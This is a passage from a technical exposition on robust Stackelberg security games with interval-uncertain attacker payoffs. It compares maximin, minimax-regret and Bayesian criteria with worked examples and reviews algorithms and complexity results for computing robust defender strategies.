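*v*(0.6, *u*) ≥ *V*(*u*) − 2 for every *u* in *U*.

If the attacker's rewards are 2 and 8, the defender gets −3, whereas a defender who knew the rewards would have got −1, so the regret is 2. If the rewards are 8 and 2, the defender gets −4 instead of −2, and the regret is again 2. If both rewards are 5, the regret is 0.5.

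A maximum regret of 2 means that the defender's expected payoff is at most 2 below what a defender who knew the attacker's payoffs could expect. It does not limit the loss to 2. Both are expected payoffs over the random assignment of guards, which even the informed defender can't predict, and the defender still loses 10 if A is attacked while unguarded. Like the maximin guarantee, this one no longer holds if the true payoffs lie outside the intervals.

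Besides ranking strategies, the maximum regret gives an upper bound on the value of learning the attacker's payoffs, because it is the most the defender can lose by not knowing them. For a defender using *x* = 0.6, even a perfect intelligence report on the attacker's preferences is worth at most 2, in the same units as the losses.

### Maximin: securing a floor

Maximin suits a defender who is accountable for a minimum level of performance whatever the attacker's payoffs turn out to be. Coverage of *x* = 2/3 guarantees an average loss of at most 3.33 per attack, the lowest limit that any coverage can guarantee. At *x* = 0.6 the limit is 4. This guarantee is most useful when there are many attacks to average over, as in a wildlife park. If one bad attack on a target would be a catastrophe, limiting the average loss is the wrong goal, and the defender should assign a higher loss to that target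 from the start.

The objection to maximin is that its better guaranteed payoff may not justify the protection it gives up. In the three-target game of Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, maximin always keeps the guard at the first target. Its maximum regret is 11, the full difference that a guard makes at the second target. The minimax-regret strategy covers the three targets with probabilities 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22 and has a maximum regret of 6.2. Its worst payoff is −6.66, against −6 for maximin. Maximin therefore leaves the other two targets unguarded to improve the worst payoff by 0.66.

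Infrastructure planners face the same problem. Suppose a planner is deciding how much electricity-generating capacity to build in Britain. In one possible future, the country converts its home heating to hydrogen, at a great expense that doesn't depend on the planner's decision. If that future is the costliest whatever the planner builds, a planner using maximin will choose the capacity that suits it alone. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a reason to prefer regret, since the unavoidable cost drops out when the planner subtracts the best achievable result. They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely futures, with every cost drawn between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under maximin and 0.329 under minimax regret, which is about 4 per cent lower.

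Maximin can also ignore evidence. Savage discusses an example by Hodges and Lehmann in which someone watches a coin land many times and must then state a probability *q* of heads for the next toss. The fine is (1 − *q*)² if the coin lands heads and *q*² if it lands tails. If the answer is ½, the fine is ¼ whatever the coin's bias, and any other answer has a higher expected fine if the coin is fair. Maximin therefore gives ½ even after a hundred heads in a row. If the true probability of heads is *p*, the expected fine is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Nobody can avoid the second term, so the regret is (*q* − *p*)², and the rule that minimises the maximum regret does use the tosses. Savage concludes that the common complaint that minimax rules are absurdly pessimistic applies only to rules based on payoffs, not to those based on regret.

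A defender who wants a guaranteed minimum payoff can consistently reply that the objections assume something else matters. But the defender should check how much the choice of defence can raise that minimum before accepting worse results on other measures.

### Minimax regret: measuring against what was achievable

Minimising regret suits a defender whose performance someone will later compare with what was possible. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend it for elected politicians who may have to justify their decisions afterwards, and a security agency facing an inquiry is in much the same position. An inquiry that establishes what the attacker wanted will ask how much better the agency could have done, which at *x* = 0.6 is never more than 2.

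A planner who minimises the largest regret also balances two opposite mistakes, while one who uses maximin considers only the lowest payoff. Manski illustrates this with a choice between two medical treatments. Suppose treatment A saves between 30% and 90% of patients and treatment B between 40% and 60%. Under maximin, the planner gives everyone B, because 40% is better than 30%, and ignores the possibility that A is far better. Under minimax regret, a planner who can split the patients gives B to 37.5% of them and A to the rest. The largest possible shortfall is then 18.75 percentage points, whichever treatment is better.

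In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021) use minimax regret to plan ranger patrols when the defender knows only ranges for the factors that govern poachers' behaviour. They prefer it to maximin because they consider it less conservative and closer to how people feel about decisions.

That second reason is open to challenge. If regret is a feeling, the defender can have it only after finding out what the attacker wanted, and usually the defender sees only which target the attacker struck. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, therefore assumes that a decision maker feels regret only on learning enough to be sure that another action would have been better. In the two-target example, this version leads back to maximin. If the attacker strikes A, a defender at 0.6 knows that 2/3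 would have been better, because the defender would have lost 3.33 instead of 4 against every attacker who strikes A at 0.6. A defender at 2/3 never learns that another coverage would certainly have been better, whichever target the attacker strikes.

Savage had already rejected the psychological reading. He preferred to call the quantity "loss", because "regret" wrongly suggests that the decision maker must eventually learn its size. On his view, it measures how far a decision falls short of the best one, whether or not anybody finds out. The choice between 0.6 and 2/3 can therefore depend on whether the defender cares about the shortfall itself or about discovering it.

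### When a third option changes the ranking

The best-known objection to minimax regret concerns options that the defender does not choose. Suppose operational constraints leave only two strategies, 0.6 and 2/3. The largest regret at 0.6 is 0.67, from an attack on A in which the defender loses 4 instead of 3.33. The largest regret at 2/3 is 0.33, from an attack on B in which the defender loses 3.33 instead of 3. Minimax regret therefore selects 2/3.

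Now a third strategy becomes available, with a coverage of 0.2 at A. It does very badly against most attackers, and its maximum regret is 5. But against an attacker with rewards of 2 and 8 the defender would lose only 1 with it, which raises the benchmark for measuring the regret of the other two strategies. The maximum regret rises to 2 for a coverage of 0.6 and to 2.33 for a coverage of 2/3. Adding a strategy that the defender would never use has therefore changed the minimax regret choice from 2/3 to 0.6.

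This violates the principle of *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Herman Chernoff raised the objection in 1954, and Savage compares the behaviour to that of a customer who switches from chicken to duck on hearing that the butcher also has geese. Maximin doesn't have this problem, because a strategy's worst payoff does not depend on which other strategies are available.

An ordinary regulation can also produce this effect. Suppose a rule requires a guard at A, the more valuable target, at least half the time. The maximin and minimax-regret strategies, 2/3 and 0.6, both comply already. But the rule removes the low coverages of A that an informed defender would have used against attackers who prefer B, so the best permitted payoff against those attackers is now −2.5. The regret from an attack on B falls to 5*x* − 2.5. The minimax-regret strategy therefore moves to 0.7, where the regret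 lines now cross, while maximin stays at 2/3.

Anderson and Zachary show that if a plan is the cheapest in at least one scenario, someone can always make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitably designed option. This matters when the options come from firms competing for a contract. In another example, a planner choosing from projects X, Y and Z builds only Y. If the planner removes Z from the list, the choice becomes X and Y together, even though Z was not chosen in the first place. They also give three options that form a cycle, in which each loses to another when the planner compares them two at a time.

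Savage replied that it would indeed be absurd to claim that the rule finds the best option, but that nobody he knew did. He defended it as a rule of thumb for people who cannot say what "best" means without probabilities, and added that a committee might reasonably compromise on duck after learning that goose was available. He had changed his mind by the 1972 edition, and his new preface lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that breaking an axiom is not enough to condemn a criterion, because the context of the decision matters. Manski took up that argument in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) and added that when there is only one minimax-regret choice, no other option dominates it.

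Minimax regret keeps some independence from added options. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) characterises the criterion by a set of axioms. Under one of them, as Anderson and Zachary explain, if each scenario has an existing option at least as good as a new one, adding the new option cannot change the choice unless it is itself chosen. Adding a coverage of 0.1 to the choice between 0.6 and 2/3 would therefore change nothing, because 0.1 is never the best of the three. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds on Stoye's axioms.

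An option can thus affect the ranking only if it would have been the best choice against some attacker. Whether the ranking should depend on such options depends on the defender's aim. If an inquiry will judge the defender against the permitted alternatives, the defender has a reason to move from 0.6 to 0.7 when the rule changes those alternatives. But a defender who cares only about the losses has no reason to move, because the rule change leaves the payoffs at both coverages the same.

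### When an unlikely attacker decides

Neither maximin nor minimax regret takes account of how likely each attacker is. Suppose the defender is 99% sure that *r*B is at least as large as *r*A. Setting *x* = 0.5 then gives a loss of 2.5 with probability 0.99 and 5 otherwise, about 2.53 on average. Maximin keeps the coverage at 2/3, where the loss is 3.33 in either case.

The minimax-regret plan depends on very few of the possible attackers. In the two-target example, only two matter, one with rewards of 8 and 2 and the other with rewards of 2 and 8. Both are far-fetched combinations that independent intervals allow. Anderson and Zachary prove more generally that if a plan consists of *n* adjustable numbers, then under mild mathematical conditions at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the minimax answer, and deleting the rest would not change it. They conclude that a planner who avoids arbitrary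 probabilities often ends up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

If the expert lowers the upper bound on *r*A from 8 to 6, the minimax-regret coverage falls from 0.6 to about 0.57 and its worst-case payoff drops from −4 to −4.33, while the maximin strategy does not change. Minimax regret makes more use of the attacker's intervals, so it is more sensitive to errors in them. The two strategies nearly coincide when the intervals are very wide. With bounds of 1 and 100, an informed defender could avoid nearly all losses against the extreme attackers, so regret is almost the same as loss, and the minimax-regret coverage is 0.663.

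An example that Savage credits to Herman Rubin shows how guarding against one awkward case can make an estimate worse in most others. A statistician estimates a coin's bias from 100,000 tosses, and the penalty is the squared error. The natural estimate is the fraction of heads. The minimax estimate moves that fraction very slightly towards ½, which lowers the maximum penalty by 0.64%. But the minimax estimate is better only if the true bias is within about 0.04 of ½. Most people would use the fraction of heads, and Savage's explanation is that they don't believe strongly enough that the coin is nearly fair.

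One remedy is to use a little information about how likely each scenario is. Anderson and Zachary suggest letting the planner state, for example, that an extreme scenario is less likely than the core scenario it exaggerates, and then preparing for the worst probabilities that satisfy such statements. In a security game, this gives a distributionally robust strategy, which maximises the defender's expected payoff under the worst prior in a specified set.

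### Expected payoff: letting beliefs count

A defender with good evidence for their beliefs about attackers should use those beliefs. The 99% example is enough to show this, since a maximin defender loses about 0.8 more per attack than one who uses the evidence.

There is also a more theoretical argument for maximising expected payoff. Savage showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if they had probabilities for the possible states of the world and maximised expected utility. One condition is that if two options give the same result in some state, that state should not affect the choice between them. Maximin breaks this condition because it ranks two patrol plans equal if they do equally badly in the worst case, even when one is better in every other case. Anderson and Zachary prove a similar result for regret. Any continuous rule that ranks options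 by their regrets and respects the independence of irrelevant alternatives amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. For a Bayesian, the strategy with the lowest expected regret also has the highest expected payoff, because the benchmark *V*(*u*) is the same for every strategy.

The weakness of this argument is that it doesn't determine which probabilities the defender should use. A defender can invent a prior and act consistently on it, but has no reason to expect the attacker to conform to it. Equal probabilities are not a neutral default, because they depend on how the defender lists the possibilities. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) includes an example in which an investor who assigns equal probabilities changes investments on learning that there is no life on Mars. In a security game, a uniform prior on each reward differs from a uniform prior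 on the ratio of the rewards.

The Bayesian strategy can also change abruptly when the probabilities change slightly. Suppose the attacker's rewards for targets A and B are either 8 and 2 or 2 and 8. If the first pair has a probability above one third, the best coverage of A is 0.8. If it is below one third, the best is 0.2. A defender who knows only that the probability is "about a third" cannot tell which coverage to choose, and stands to lose 8 by choosing 0.2 if the first pair is the true one.

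### Which criterion for which defender

Mathematicians have looked for a criterion without such faults since at least Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, an axiomatic study of rules for deciding under ignorance. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight desirable properties and notes that none of the common criteria has them all. Nordbrock's refinement of minimax regret has them all only for some decision problems. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* favours a compromise by Leonid Hurwicz that scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results. Someone must also supply the weight, which can change the defender's choice. In the two-target example, a defender who puts more than two thirds of the weight on the worst result chooses 2/3, and one who puts half the weight on it chooses 0.8.

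There is probably no single right criterion, because a defender who is clear about the facts still has to decide whether to care about the lowest payoff, the shortfall from the best payoff or the average. Some features of a case make this decision easier.

Maximising expected payoff is easiest to justify where there are records of many attacks, as in a well-patrolled park, and attackers' preferences change slowly enough for the records to stay relevant. It is hardest to justify where the prior would come from a few experts who have never seen an attack.

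Without a believable prior, the defender should calculate both the maximin and the minimax-regret strategies and compare their worst payoffs and maximum regrets. In the two-target example, moving from the minimax-regret strategy (0.6) to the maximin strategy (2/3) improves the worst payoff by 0.67 and raises the maximum regret by 0.33, so a defender with no strong preference has good reason to choose maximin. In the game of Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, the same move improves the worst payoff by about as much, 0.66, but raises the maximum regret by 4.8, so the defender would need a very good reason to choose maximin. The results differ because a guard removes the whole loss at either target in the first game, but barely reduces the damage at the most exposed target in the second.

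An agency can reasonably let accountability influence its choice of criterion. If it has promised a minimum level of protection, it has a reason to use maximin even when this greatly lowers its expected payoff. Regret may suit an agency that expects an inquiry with access to the attacker's plans, provided it fixes the list of permitted strategies before anyone with an interest in the result can add to it.

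## Computing the best worst-case strategy

Finding the maximin strategy took one line of algebra with one guard and two targets. It is harder with a hundred targets, because the defender's worst payoff depends on which targets the attacker might choose, and those targets depend on the coverages the defender is trying to find. Kiekintveld and colleagues solved this problem for interchangeable guards who can protect any target. Their method needs only arithmetic and handles thousands of targets.

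### Which targets the attacker might choose

For any given coverages, the attacker's expected payoff from each target can fall anywhere in a range, because the target's reward and penalty can lie anywhere within their intervals. At the maximin coverages in the two-target example, 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, the attacker's expected payoff is between 0.67 and 2.67 for attacking A and between 1.33 and 5.33 for attacking B.

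The attacker's guarantee, *R*, is the largest of the targets' lowest possible values, and the attacker can get at least this much whatever the true payoffs are. Here *R* is 1.33, the lowest possible value of B. A target is in the potential attack set exactly when its highest possible value is at least *R*, because the best alternative is worth no more than *R* when the other targets have their lowest payoffs. At these coverages, both A and B are in the set. If the coverage of A rises to 0.9, A is worth at most 0.8 and B is worth at least 1.8, so A drops out.

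The defender's worst payoff is the lowest expected payoff at any target in the set.

Computers can solve very large *linear programs*, which maximise a linear quantity subject to linear limits. If the attacker's payoffs are known, one linear program per target is enough. Each finds the best strategy that leads the attacker to strike that target, and the defender uses the best of these strategies. If the payoffs are known only within intervals, the defender can't steer the attacker to one known target. The defender's worst payoff can also jump when a target enters or leaves the set of targets the attacker might strike, which a linear objective can't do. For example, with bounds of 4 and 6 on both rewards, the worst loss falls smoothly towards 4 as the coverage of A rises towards 0.6, then drops to about 3 when A leaves the set.

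The defender could solve the problem once for each possible potential attack set, but thirty targets have more than a billion such sets. The problem can also be written as a *mixed-integer program*, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here each of those variables is 1 if a particular target is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Solving the program gives an exact answer, but the solving time can grow very quickly with the number of these variables.

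### Searching over payoffs

Kiekintveld and colleagues instead ask whether the defender can guarantee a given payoff *D*. A strategy that guarantees −3 also guarantees −4, so the answer is yes up to some value of *D* and no beyond it. *Binary search* finds that value by testing the midpoint of the range of possible payoffs, keeping the half that must contain the value, and repeating until the range is narrower than the error the defender will tolerate.

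To guarantee *D*, the defender has to make every target safe in one of two ways. One is to cover the target so well that an attack on it costs no more than *D* allows. Solving the defender's expected payoff for the coverage gives the least that will do:

(*D* − payoff with no guard) / (payoff with a guard − payoff with no guard).

The other is to make the target so unattractive that no attacker within the bounds would strike it. The top of its range must then fall to *R* or just below, which takes a coverage of

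(highest reward − *R*) / (highest reward − highest penalty).

If either formula gives a negative number, the target needs no coverage. If a formula gives more than 1, that way of making the target safe is impossible. For each target, the defender uses whichever way needs less coverage.

The second formula requires *R*, which depends on the coverages. The target that supplies *R* is always in the potential attack set, so the defender has to make it safe in the first way. This target isn't known in advance, so the algorithm tries each target in turn. It gives the candidate just enough coverage to guarantee *D* and calculates *R* from the bottom of the candidate's range. Any extra coverage there would lower *R* and make the other targets harder to rule out.

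The candidate really supplies *R* only if no other target has a higher bottom value. The algorithm therefore also requires each other target to have a coverage of at least

(lowest reward − *R*) / (lowest reward − lowest penalty).

If the coverages add up to no more than the number of guards, the defender can guarantee *D*. If every candidate fails, the defender can't. (The last requirement keeps the bookkeeping consistent but never changes the final answer. If another target had a higher bottom value, the attacker's guarantee would be higher than assumed, and the potential attack set could only shrink.)

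The method as printed in the 2013 paper has two errors that an implementation needs to correct. The three coverage formulas give one minus the fraction needed, and the midpoint formula subtracts the two ends of the range instead of adding them. The earlier paper by Kiekintveld and Kreinovich, which uses a simpler model, has the correct coverage formulas but the same midpoint error. The search would never stop with that error, so the code used for the published timings can't have contained it.

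### Two checks by hand

In the two-target example with bounds of 2 and 8, we can test *D* = −10/3 (about −3.33) with B as the target that supplies *R*. Limiting the loss at B to 3.33 requires a coverage of 1/3, so B is worth at least 2/3 × 2 = 1.33 to the attacker. Limiting the loss at A to 3.33 requires a coverage of 2/3, while making A unattractive would require 1 − 1.33/8 = 0.83. The defender chooses the lower coverage, 2/3. The total is exactly one guard, so the payoff is achievable, and the coverages are those of the maximin strategy.

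Now take *D* = −3. The table shows the same calculation, and adds a case with bounds of 4 and 6.

| Bounds on both rewards | Payoff tested | Coverage of B | *R* | Coverage of A to limit the loss | Coverage of A to make it unattractive | Guards needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | −3.33 | 0.333 | 1.33 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 2 and 8 | −3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| 4 and 6 | −3.05 | 0.39 | 2.44 | 0.695 | 0.593 | 0.983 |

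At −3 the defender is a tenth of a guard short. Making A the candidate doesn't help. A needs coverage of 0.7, which leaves *R* at only 0.6, and B then also needs 0.7 to keep its bottom value from exceeding *R*. The total is 1.4, so the defender can't guarantee −3.

With bounds of 4 and 6, deterring the attacker from A takes less coverage than limiting the loss there, so information about the attacker's payoffs improves the defence. Deterrence never has this advantage with bounds of 2 and 8.

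In an interval game, extra protection in the wrong place can worsen the guarantee. The strategy in the last row leaves 0.017 of a guard unused. Adding it to A does no harm, but adding it to B makes B less attractive, so an attacker with rewards of 6 at A and 4 at B now prefers A, and the defender loses 4.07 instead of 3.05.

### Speed

Each check tries every target as the candidate and does a few calculations on every other target, so the work per check grows with the square of the number of targets. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the accuracy. For *n* targets and a tolerated error of ε, the total running time is proportional to *n*² × log(1/ε). If the defender's payoffs span 100 points, an error of 0.01 takes 14 halvings of that range and an error of 0.0001 takes 20, so making the error a hundred times smaller adds less than half to the running time.

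Kiekintveld and colleagues compared this algorithm with a mixed-integer program that solves the same problem exactly. They averaged running times over 30 random games with one guard for every five targets. The defender lost between 0 and 100 in a successful attack, the lower bound on the attacker's reward was between 0 and 100, and the upper bound was up to 20 higher. At the highest accuracy tested, the algorithm solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time the integer program needed for 300.

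The algorithm's times for 10,000 targets were all under 35 seconds. The paper lists the integer program's solver as GLPK, a free program, in the text but as CPLEX, a commercial one, in a caption. Commercial solvers are usually much faster, so the choice of solver may explain part of the gap at 300 targets. But a faster solver would be unlikely to close the gap between 300 targets and 10,000.

Speed also makes it practical to test every one of the expert's bounds by moving it and solving again.

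### The price of robustness

Preparing for every attacker within the bounds lowers the defender's payoff when the attacker turns out to be the expected one. Kiekintveld and colleagues call this loss the price of robustness. They measured it in the 200 random games mentioned earlier, in which the defender lost between 10 and 20 in a successful attack and the attacker gained between 10 and 20.

The defender lost little by using the robust coverages, both against an attacker who observed them and chose the best response, and against one who kept to the attack that was optimal when the defender knew the payoffs exactly. The defender could guarantee a high payoff when the intervals for the attacker's payoffs were narrow.

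The price of robustness is the regret against one particular attacker. If the rewards in the two-target example are in fact 5 and 5, a defender using the maximin strategy for bounds of 2 and 8 loses 3.33, while an informed defender would lose 2.5. The regret is therefore 0.83, a third of the informed defender's loss. With bounds of 4 and 6 it is about 0.5. But the maximin strategy avoids the loss of 5 that the defender would incur with the point-estimate strategy if the reward at A were slightly higher than the guess.

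These results are much worse than the small decrease in the random games, where no target was worth more than twice as much as another to either side. The random games covered many combinations of payoffs, but all were of this one general type, so the small decrease is weak evidence about games in which a few targets matter far more than the rest.

### Games with several moves

In the games so far, the attacker makes one choice, but an intruder crossing a guarded site makes many and may notice patrols on the way. Game theorists model this as an *extensive-form game*, a tree in which each branch is a move and a player may be unable to tell some positions apart. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm were the first to look for robust commitments in these games, in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*.

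Their *robust Stackelberg solution* is the maximin strategy for a whole plan of movement. The leader commits to a plan *x*, the worst payoffs *u* within the bounds *U* then apply, and the follower makes the best response to *x* under those payoffs, with ties going the leader's way. The leader chooses *x* to achieve

max over *x* of min over *u* in *U* of max over best responses *y* to (*x*, *u*) of the leader's payoff.

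Robust optimisation usually requires a plan to satisfy every constraint for every possible value of the unknowns. In a security game, the defender would need a plan that makes a single response best for the follower under all payoffs within the bounds. In the two-target example, the defender would have to cover A with a probability of at least 0.8, so that every attacker is content to strike B, and would lose at least 4 instead of 3.33. In the three-target game of Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, no coverages make one target the best choice for every attacker, so there would be no solution. Kroer and colleagues therefore let the response vary with the payoffs.

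A mixed-integer program computes the solution. It calculates the value of each of the follower's moves twice, once with every payoff at its upper bound and once with every payoff at its lower bound. It marks a move as possible if the move's upper value is at least as high as the best lower value available at the same decision point. This applies the test for the potential attack set to each decision. The program then assumes that the follower makes whichever possible moves are worst for the leader. Although the intervals allow infinitely many payoffs, the program needs only the two extremes, so its size grows at the same rate as that of a program for known payoffs.

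The program can be too pessimistic when the follower decides more than once, although Kroer and colleagues present it as exact. Suppose an intruder can rob a kiosk at the gate or go inside, and once inside can choose between an office and an archive. The kiosk is worth 5 to 6 to the intruder, the office 0 to 10 and the archive 0 to 4. The defender cares only about the archive. An intruder who prefers the archive to the office would do better to rob the kiosk, so the archive is safe. The program, however, checks each decision separately. Going inside could be the best move if the office is worth 10, and the archive could be the best target once inside if the office is worth nothing. The program combines the two and treats the archive as at risk. Their proof doesn't account for the fact that the office can't be worth 10 and nothing at once. The error is always on the safe side, since the program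 includes every attack that could happen, but the leader may get a lower guarantee than the best available, and possibly a different plan.

The researchers timed the program on poker games with very small decks and on a search game. In the search game, an intruder starts on one side of a map and tries to reach one of three goals on the other side, worth 5, 10 and 3. Two patrols each move within their own area and can see the intruder's tracks unless the intruder stops to erase them. The table gives solving times in seconds. The rows for the robust program also show how far each of the follower's payoffs could lie from its central value.

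| Program | Two-card poker | Search game, 5 moves | Search game, 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier program for known payoffs | 1 | 13 | 190 |
| Robust program, 0 | 26 | 1 | 40 |
| Robust program, 0.01 | 548 | 24 | 683 |
| Robust program, 0.1 | 209 | 36 | 955 |
| Robust program, 0.5 | 365 | 64 | 1,648 |
| Robust program, 1 | 42 | 41 | 395 |

In the six-move search game, the program for an uncertainty of 0.5 is similar in size to the earlier program with known payoffs but takes almost nine times as long to solve. Adding one move roughly doubles the number of positions in the tree, but raises the time at that level of uncertainty from 64 seconds to 1,648. The times fall again when the intervals are widest, perhaps because most moves are then clearly possible and the solver has fewer switches to set. Even the larger search game is tiny compared with a real site, so these methods are far from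 handling the 10,000 targets of the simpler model.

Kroer and colleagues also adapt the program to a follower who looks only a few moves ahead and relies on rough estimates beyond that. The leader knows those estimates only within bounds. In one version of the two-card game, against a follower who looks one move ahead, the leader expects to win 1.35 when the intervals around the estimates have size 0.01. With intervals of size 2, the leader can no longer exploit the follower's limited lookahead and expects to win nothing.

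### Whether a best strategy exists

Kroer and colleagues left open whether a robust solution always exists in games with several moves. Ananthanarayanan and Kroer (2022), in *Computing the optimal distributionally-robust strategy to commit to*, proved that it does. Their theorem concerns a leader who faces the worst prior in a specified set. If the set includes, for each possible attacker, a prior that gives that attacker probability 1, the problem becomes the ordinary worst case. The theorem covers games with several moves because they can be written as one large table with a row or column for each complete plan.

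The proof depends on how the leader's payoff jumps. A response that is not the best at some strategy is not the best at strategies very close to it either, so near any given strategy the follower chooses only among the responses tied for best at that strategy. With favourable tie-breaking, the follower picks the tied response that is best for the leader, so the leader's payoff at the strategy itself is at least as high as any value it approaches from nearby strategies. Taking the worst case over attackers preserves this property, and a function with this property reaches its maximum on any closed, bounded set of strategies.

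In the two-target example with bounds of 4 and 6, an attacker with rewards of 6 for A and 4 for B is indifferent between the targets when the coverage of A is 0.6. If that attacker picks B, the guaranteed loss is 3, and no strategy does better. If the attacker picks A, the loss is 4, and there is no best strategy, for the same reason as in Conitzer and Korzhyk's game.

Kiekintveld and colleagues count a target as a possible attack even when it can only tie, so in their model the maximum may not exist. Their algorithm avoids this problem by setting *R* very slightly too low, which makes each excluded target strictly worse for the attacker. This is also sensible in practice because, although the theorem guarantees that an optimal strategy exists, a defender who uses exactly 0.6 relies on an indifferent attacker to break the tie in the defender's favour.

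### Where the easy case ends

The fast algorithm works because the defender can decide the coverage of each target separately and then add up the results. The defender can't do this with schedules, because covering one flight can force an air marshal to cover another. The unwanted coverage may lower the attacker's guarantee and bring other flights into the potential attack set.

Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) showed in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* that, for some games with constraints on how guards are assigned, finding the best defence is NP-hard even when all the payoffs are known. This means that no known method is guaranteed to solve these games quickly as they grow. Known payoffs are intervals of zero width, so allowing wider intervals can't make the problem easier.

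The problem is just as hard when we move from security games to general payoff tables. With known payoffs, we can find the best commitment by solving one linear program per follower action. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala proved in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* that the problem becomes NP-hard when each of the follower's payoffs is known only within a range.

The proof turns a known hard problem into such a game. The problem is to decide, given *n* items and a collection of groups of three, whether *n*/3 of the groups can cover every item. In the game, the leader picks a group. The follower can either guess the leader's group, which the leader wants the follower to do correctly, or pick a single item, which rewards the follower well if the leader's group is unlikely to contain it and gives the leader nothing. The leader must therefore spread probability over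 groups that cover every item. But the follower's reward for guessing each group correctly is known only to lie between 0 and 1, so the follower may care only about the group the leader picks least often. The leader's guarantee is therefore the smallest probability given to any group in use. It reaches 3/*n* only if *n*/3 groups cover every item, so computing the best commitment would solve the original problem.

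Letchford and colleagues left open whether a fast method can get close to the best guarantee. They did show that no fast method can approximate two related problems at all unless P = NP. In the first, the leader faces one of a finite list of possible followers, with no prior over them. Even if the follower has only four actions, it is hard to tell whether the leader can guarantee a payoff of 1 or only 0. In the second, payoffs can depend on shared unknowns, so that several of them rise and fall together. Such links would rule out far-fetched attackers, so more realistic bounds can make the computation harder in games with general payoff tables.

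Similar results hold for two-level optimisation, in which a leader makes a decision and a follower then solves an optimisation problem that depends on it, as in a Stackelberg game. *On the Complexity of Robust Bilevel Optimization With Uncertain Follower's Objective* (Buchheim, Henke and Hommelsheim, 2021) studies a leader who prepares for the worst when the follower's goals are uncertain. When the goals are known only to lie within intervals, the problem can be among the hardest in Σ₂ᴾ, a class that covers questions of the form "is there a choice that works whatever the other side does?" and is generally thought to include problems harder than any in NP. When the goals come from a finite list, its complexity is at least one level lower, although the problem can be NP-hard with only two goals on the list.

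In ordinary robust optimisation, with only one decision maker, intervals add no difficulty, because the planner can set every uncertain cost at its worst end and solve the problem once. A leader can't do this, because a change in the follower's payoffs hurts the leader only by changing what the follower does, and no single combination of payoffs is obviously the worst. In the construction by Buchheim and colleagues, each uncertain number lies between −1 and 1, and its sign determines one of the follower's yes-or-no choices, so with *n* such numbers the follower can respond in 2ⁿ ways. Even finding the worst outcome of a given decision can be NP-hard.

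The best worst-case strategy is easy to compute in a security game because the attacker picks only one target, and testing for the potential attack set requires one case per target instead of 2ⁿ patterns. Giving the attacker more decisions removes this advantage.

However, intervals don't always make two-level problems hard. *The robust bilevel continuous knapsack problem with uncertain coefficients* (2019) studies a leader who sets the size of a knapsack and a follower who fills it with items, whose values to the follower are uncertain. The problem can be solved quickly when each value varies independently within an interval. It becomes NP-hard if each value can only be at one end of its interval, even though the leader then has fewer possibilities to prepare for.

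## Computing the strategy with the smallest maximum regret

To find the maximin strategy, the defender only needs to know which targets the attacker might strike, because the loss from an attack on a given target doesn't depend on the attacker's rewards. Regret does depend on them, because it compares the defender's loss with what it would have been if the defender had known the rewards. At a coverage of 0.6 in the two-target example, an attacker with rewards of 8 and 2 and an attacker with rewards of 6 and 3 both strike A, and the defender loses 4 in either case. A defender who knew the rewards would have lost 2 to the first attacker and 3.33 to the second, so the regrets are 2 and 0.67.

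### Why regret is harder than the worst case

The minimax-regret strategy is the *x* that allows the smallest value of θ for which

θ ≥ *v*(*x*′, *u*) − *v*(*x*, *u*) for every alternative strategy *x*′ and every attacker *u* in *U*.

Each attacker brings a different best alternative, and the intervals contain infinitely many attackers, so the problem has infinitely many constraints.

The problem is also not *convex*. In a convex problem, the point halfway between two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, so a solver that keeps improving its answer can't get stuck at a poor one. Here, the attacker's payoff from A under the alternative strategy is the chance that A is unguarded times the reward there, and both are unknown. A chance of 1 and a reward of 4 give a payoff of 4, and so do a chance of 0.5 and a reward of 8. Halfway between them, a chance of 0.75 and a reward of 6 give 4.5. Both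 original points therefore satisfy a constraint that A be worth at most 4, but the halfway point violates it.

Minimising the maximum regret can also be hard in ordinary planning problems, where there is no attacker and only the costs are uncertain. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) reports a result by Averbakh and Lebedev that, for linear programs, the task is NP-hard when the uncertain numbers lie in intervals but can be done quickly when there is a finite list of scenarios. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) proves that interval regret versions of many standard problems are among the hardest in Σ₂ᴾ. In these problems, the worst scenario for a given plan is easy to find, because it is the one where everything the plan uses costs as much as possible and everything else costs as little as possible. Security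 games have no such rule, and the worst attacker's payoffs can lie inside the intervals rather than at their ends.

Planners with interval costs can also fall back on the plan that is best at the midpoints, which takes little computation. Kasperski and Zieliński proved that, in a broad class of such problems, this plan's maximum regret is at most twice the smallest possible. The point-estimate strategy in a security game has no such guarantee. Suppose both rewards in the two-target example lie between 4.9 and 5.1. The midpoints still give *x* = 0.5, but an attacker with rewards of 5.1 at A and 4.9 at B then strikes A and causes a regret of 2.45. At *x* = 0.51 every attacker strikes B, and the regret is never more than 0.1.

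### A growing list of attackers

Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues published MIRAGE, the first method for computing minimax regret in security games. It uses the fact that a finite list of attackers is much easier to handle than an interval of payoffs.

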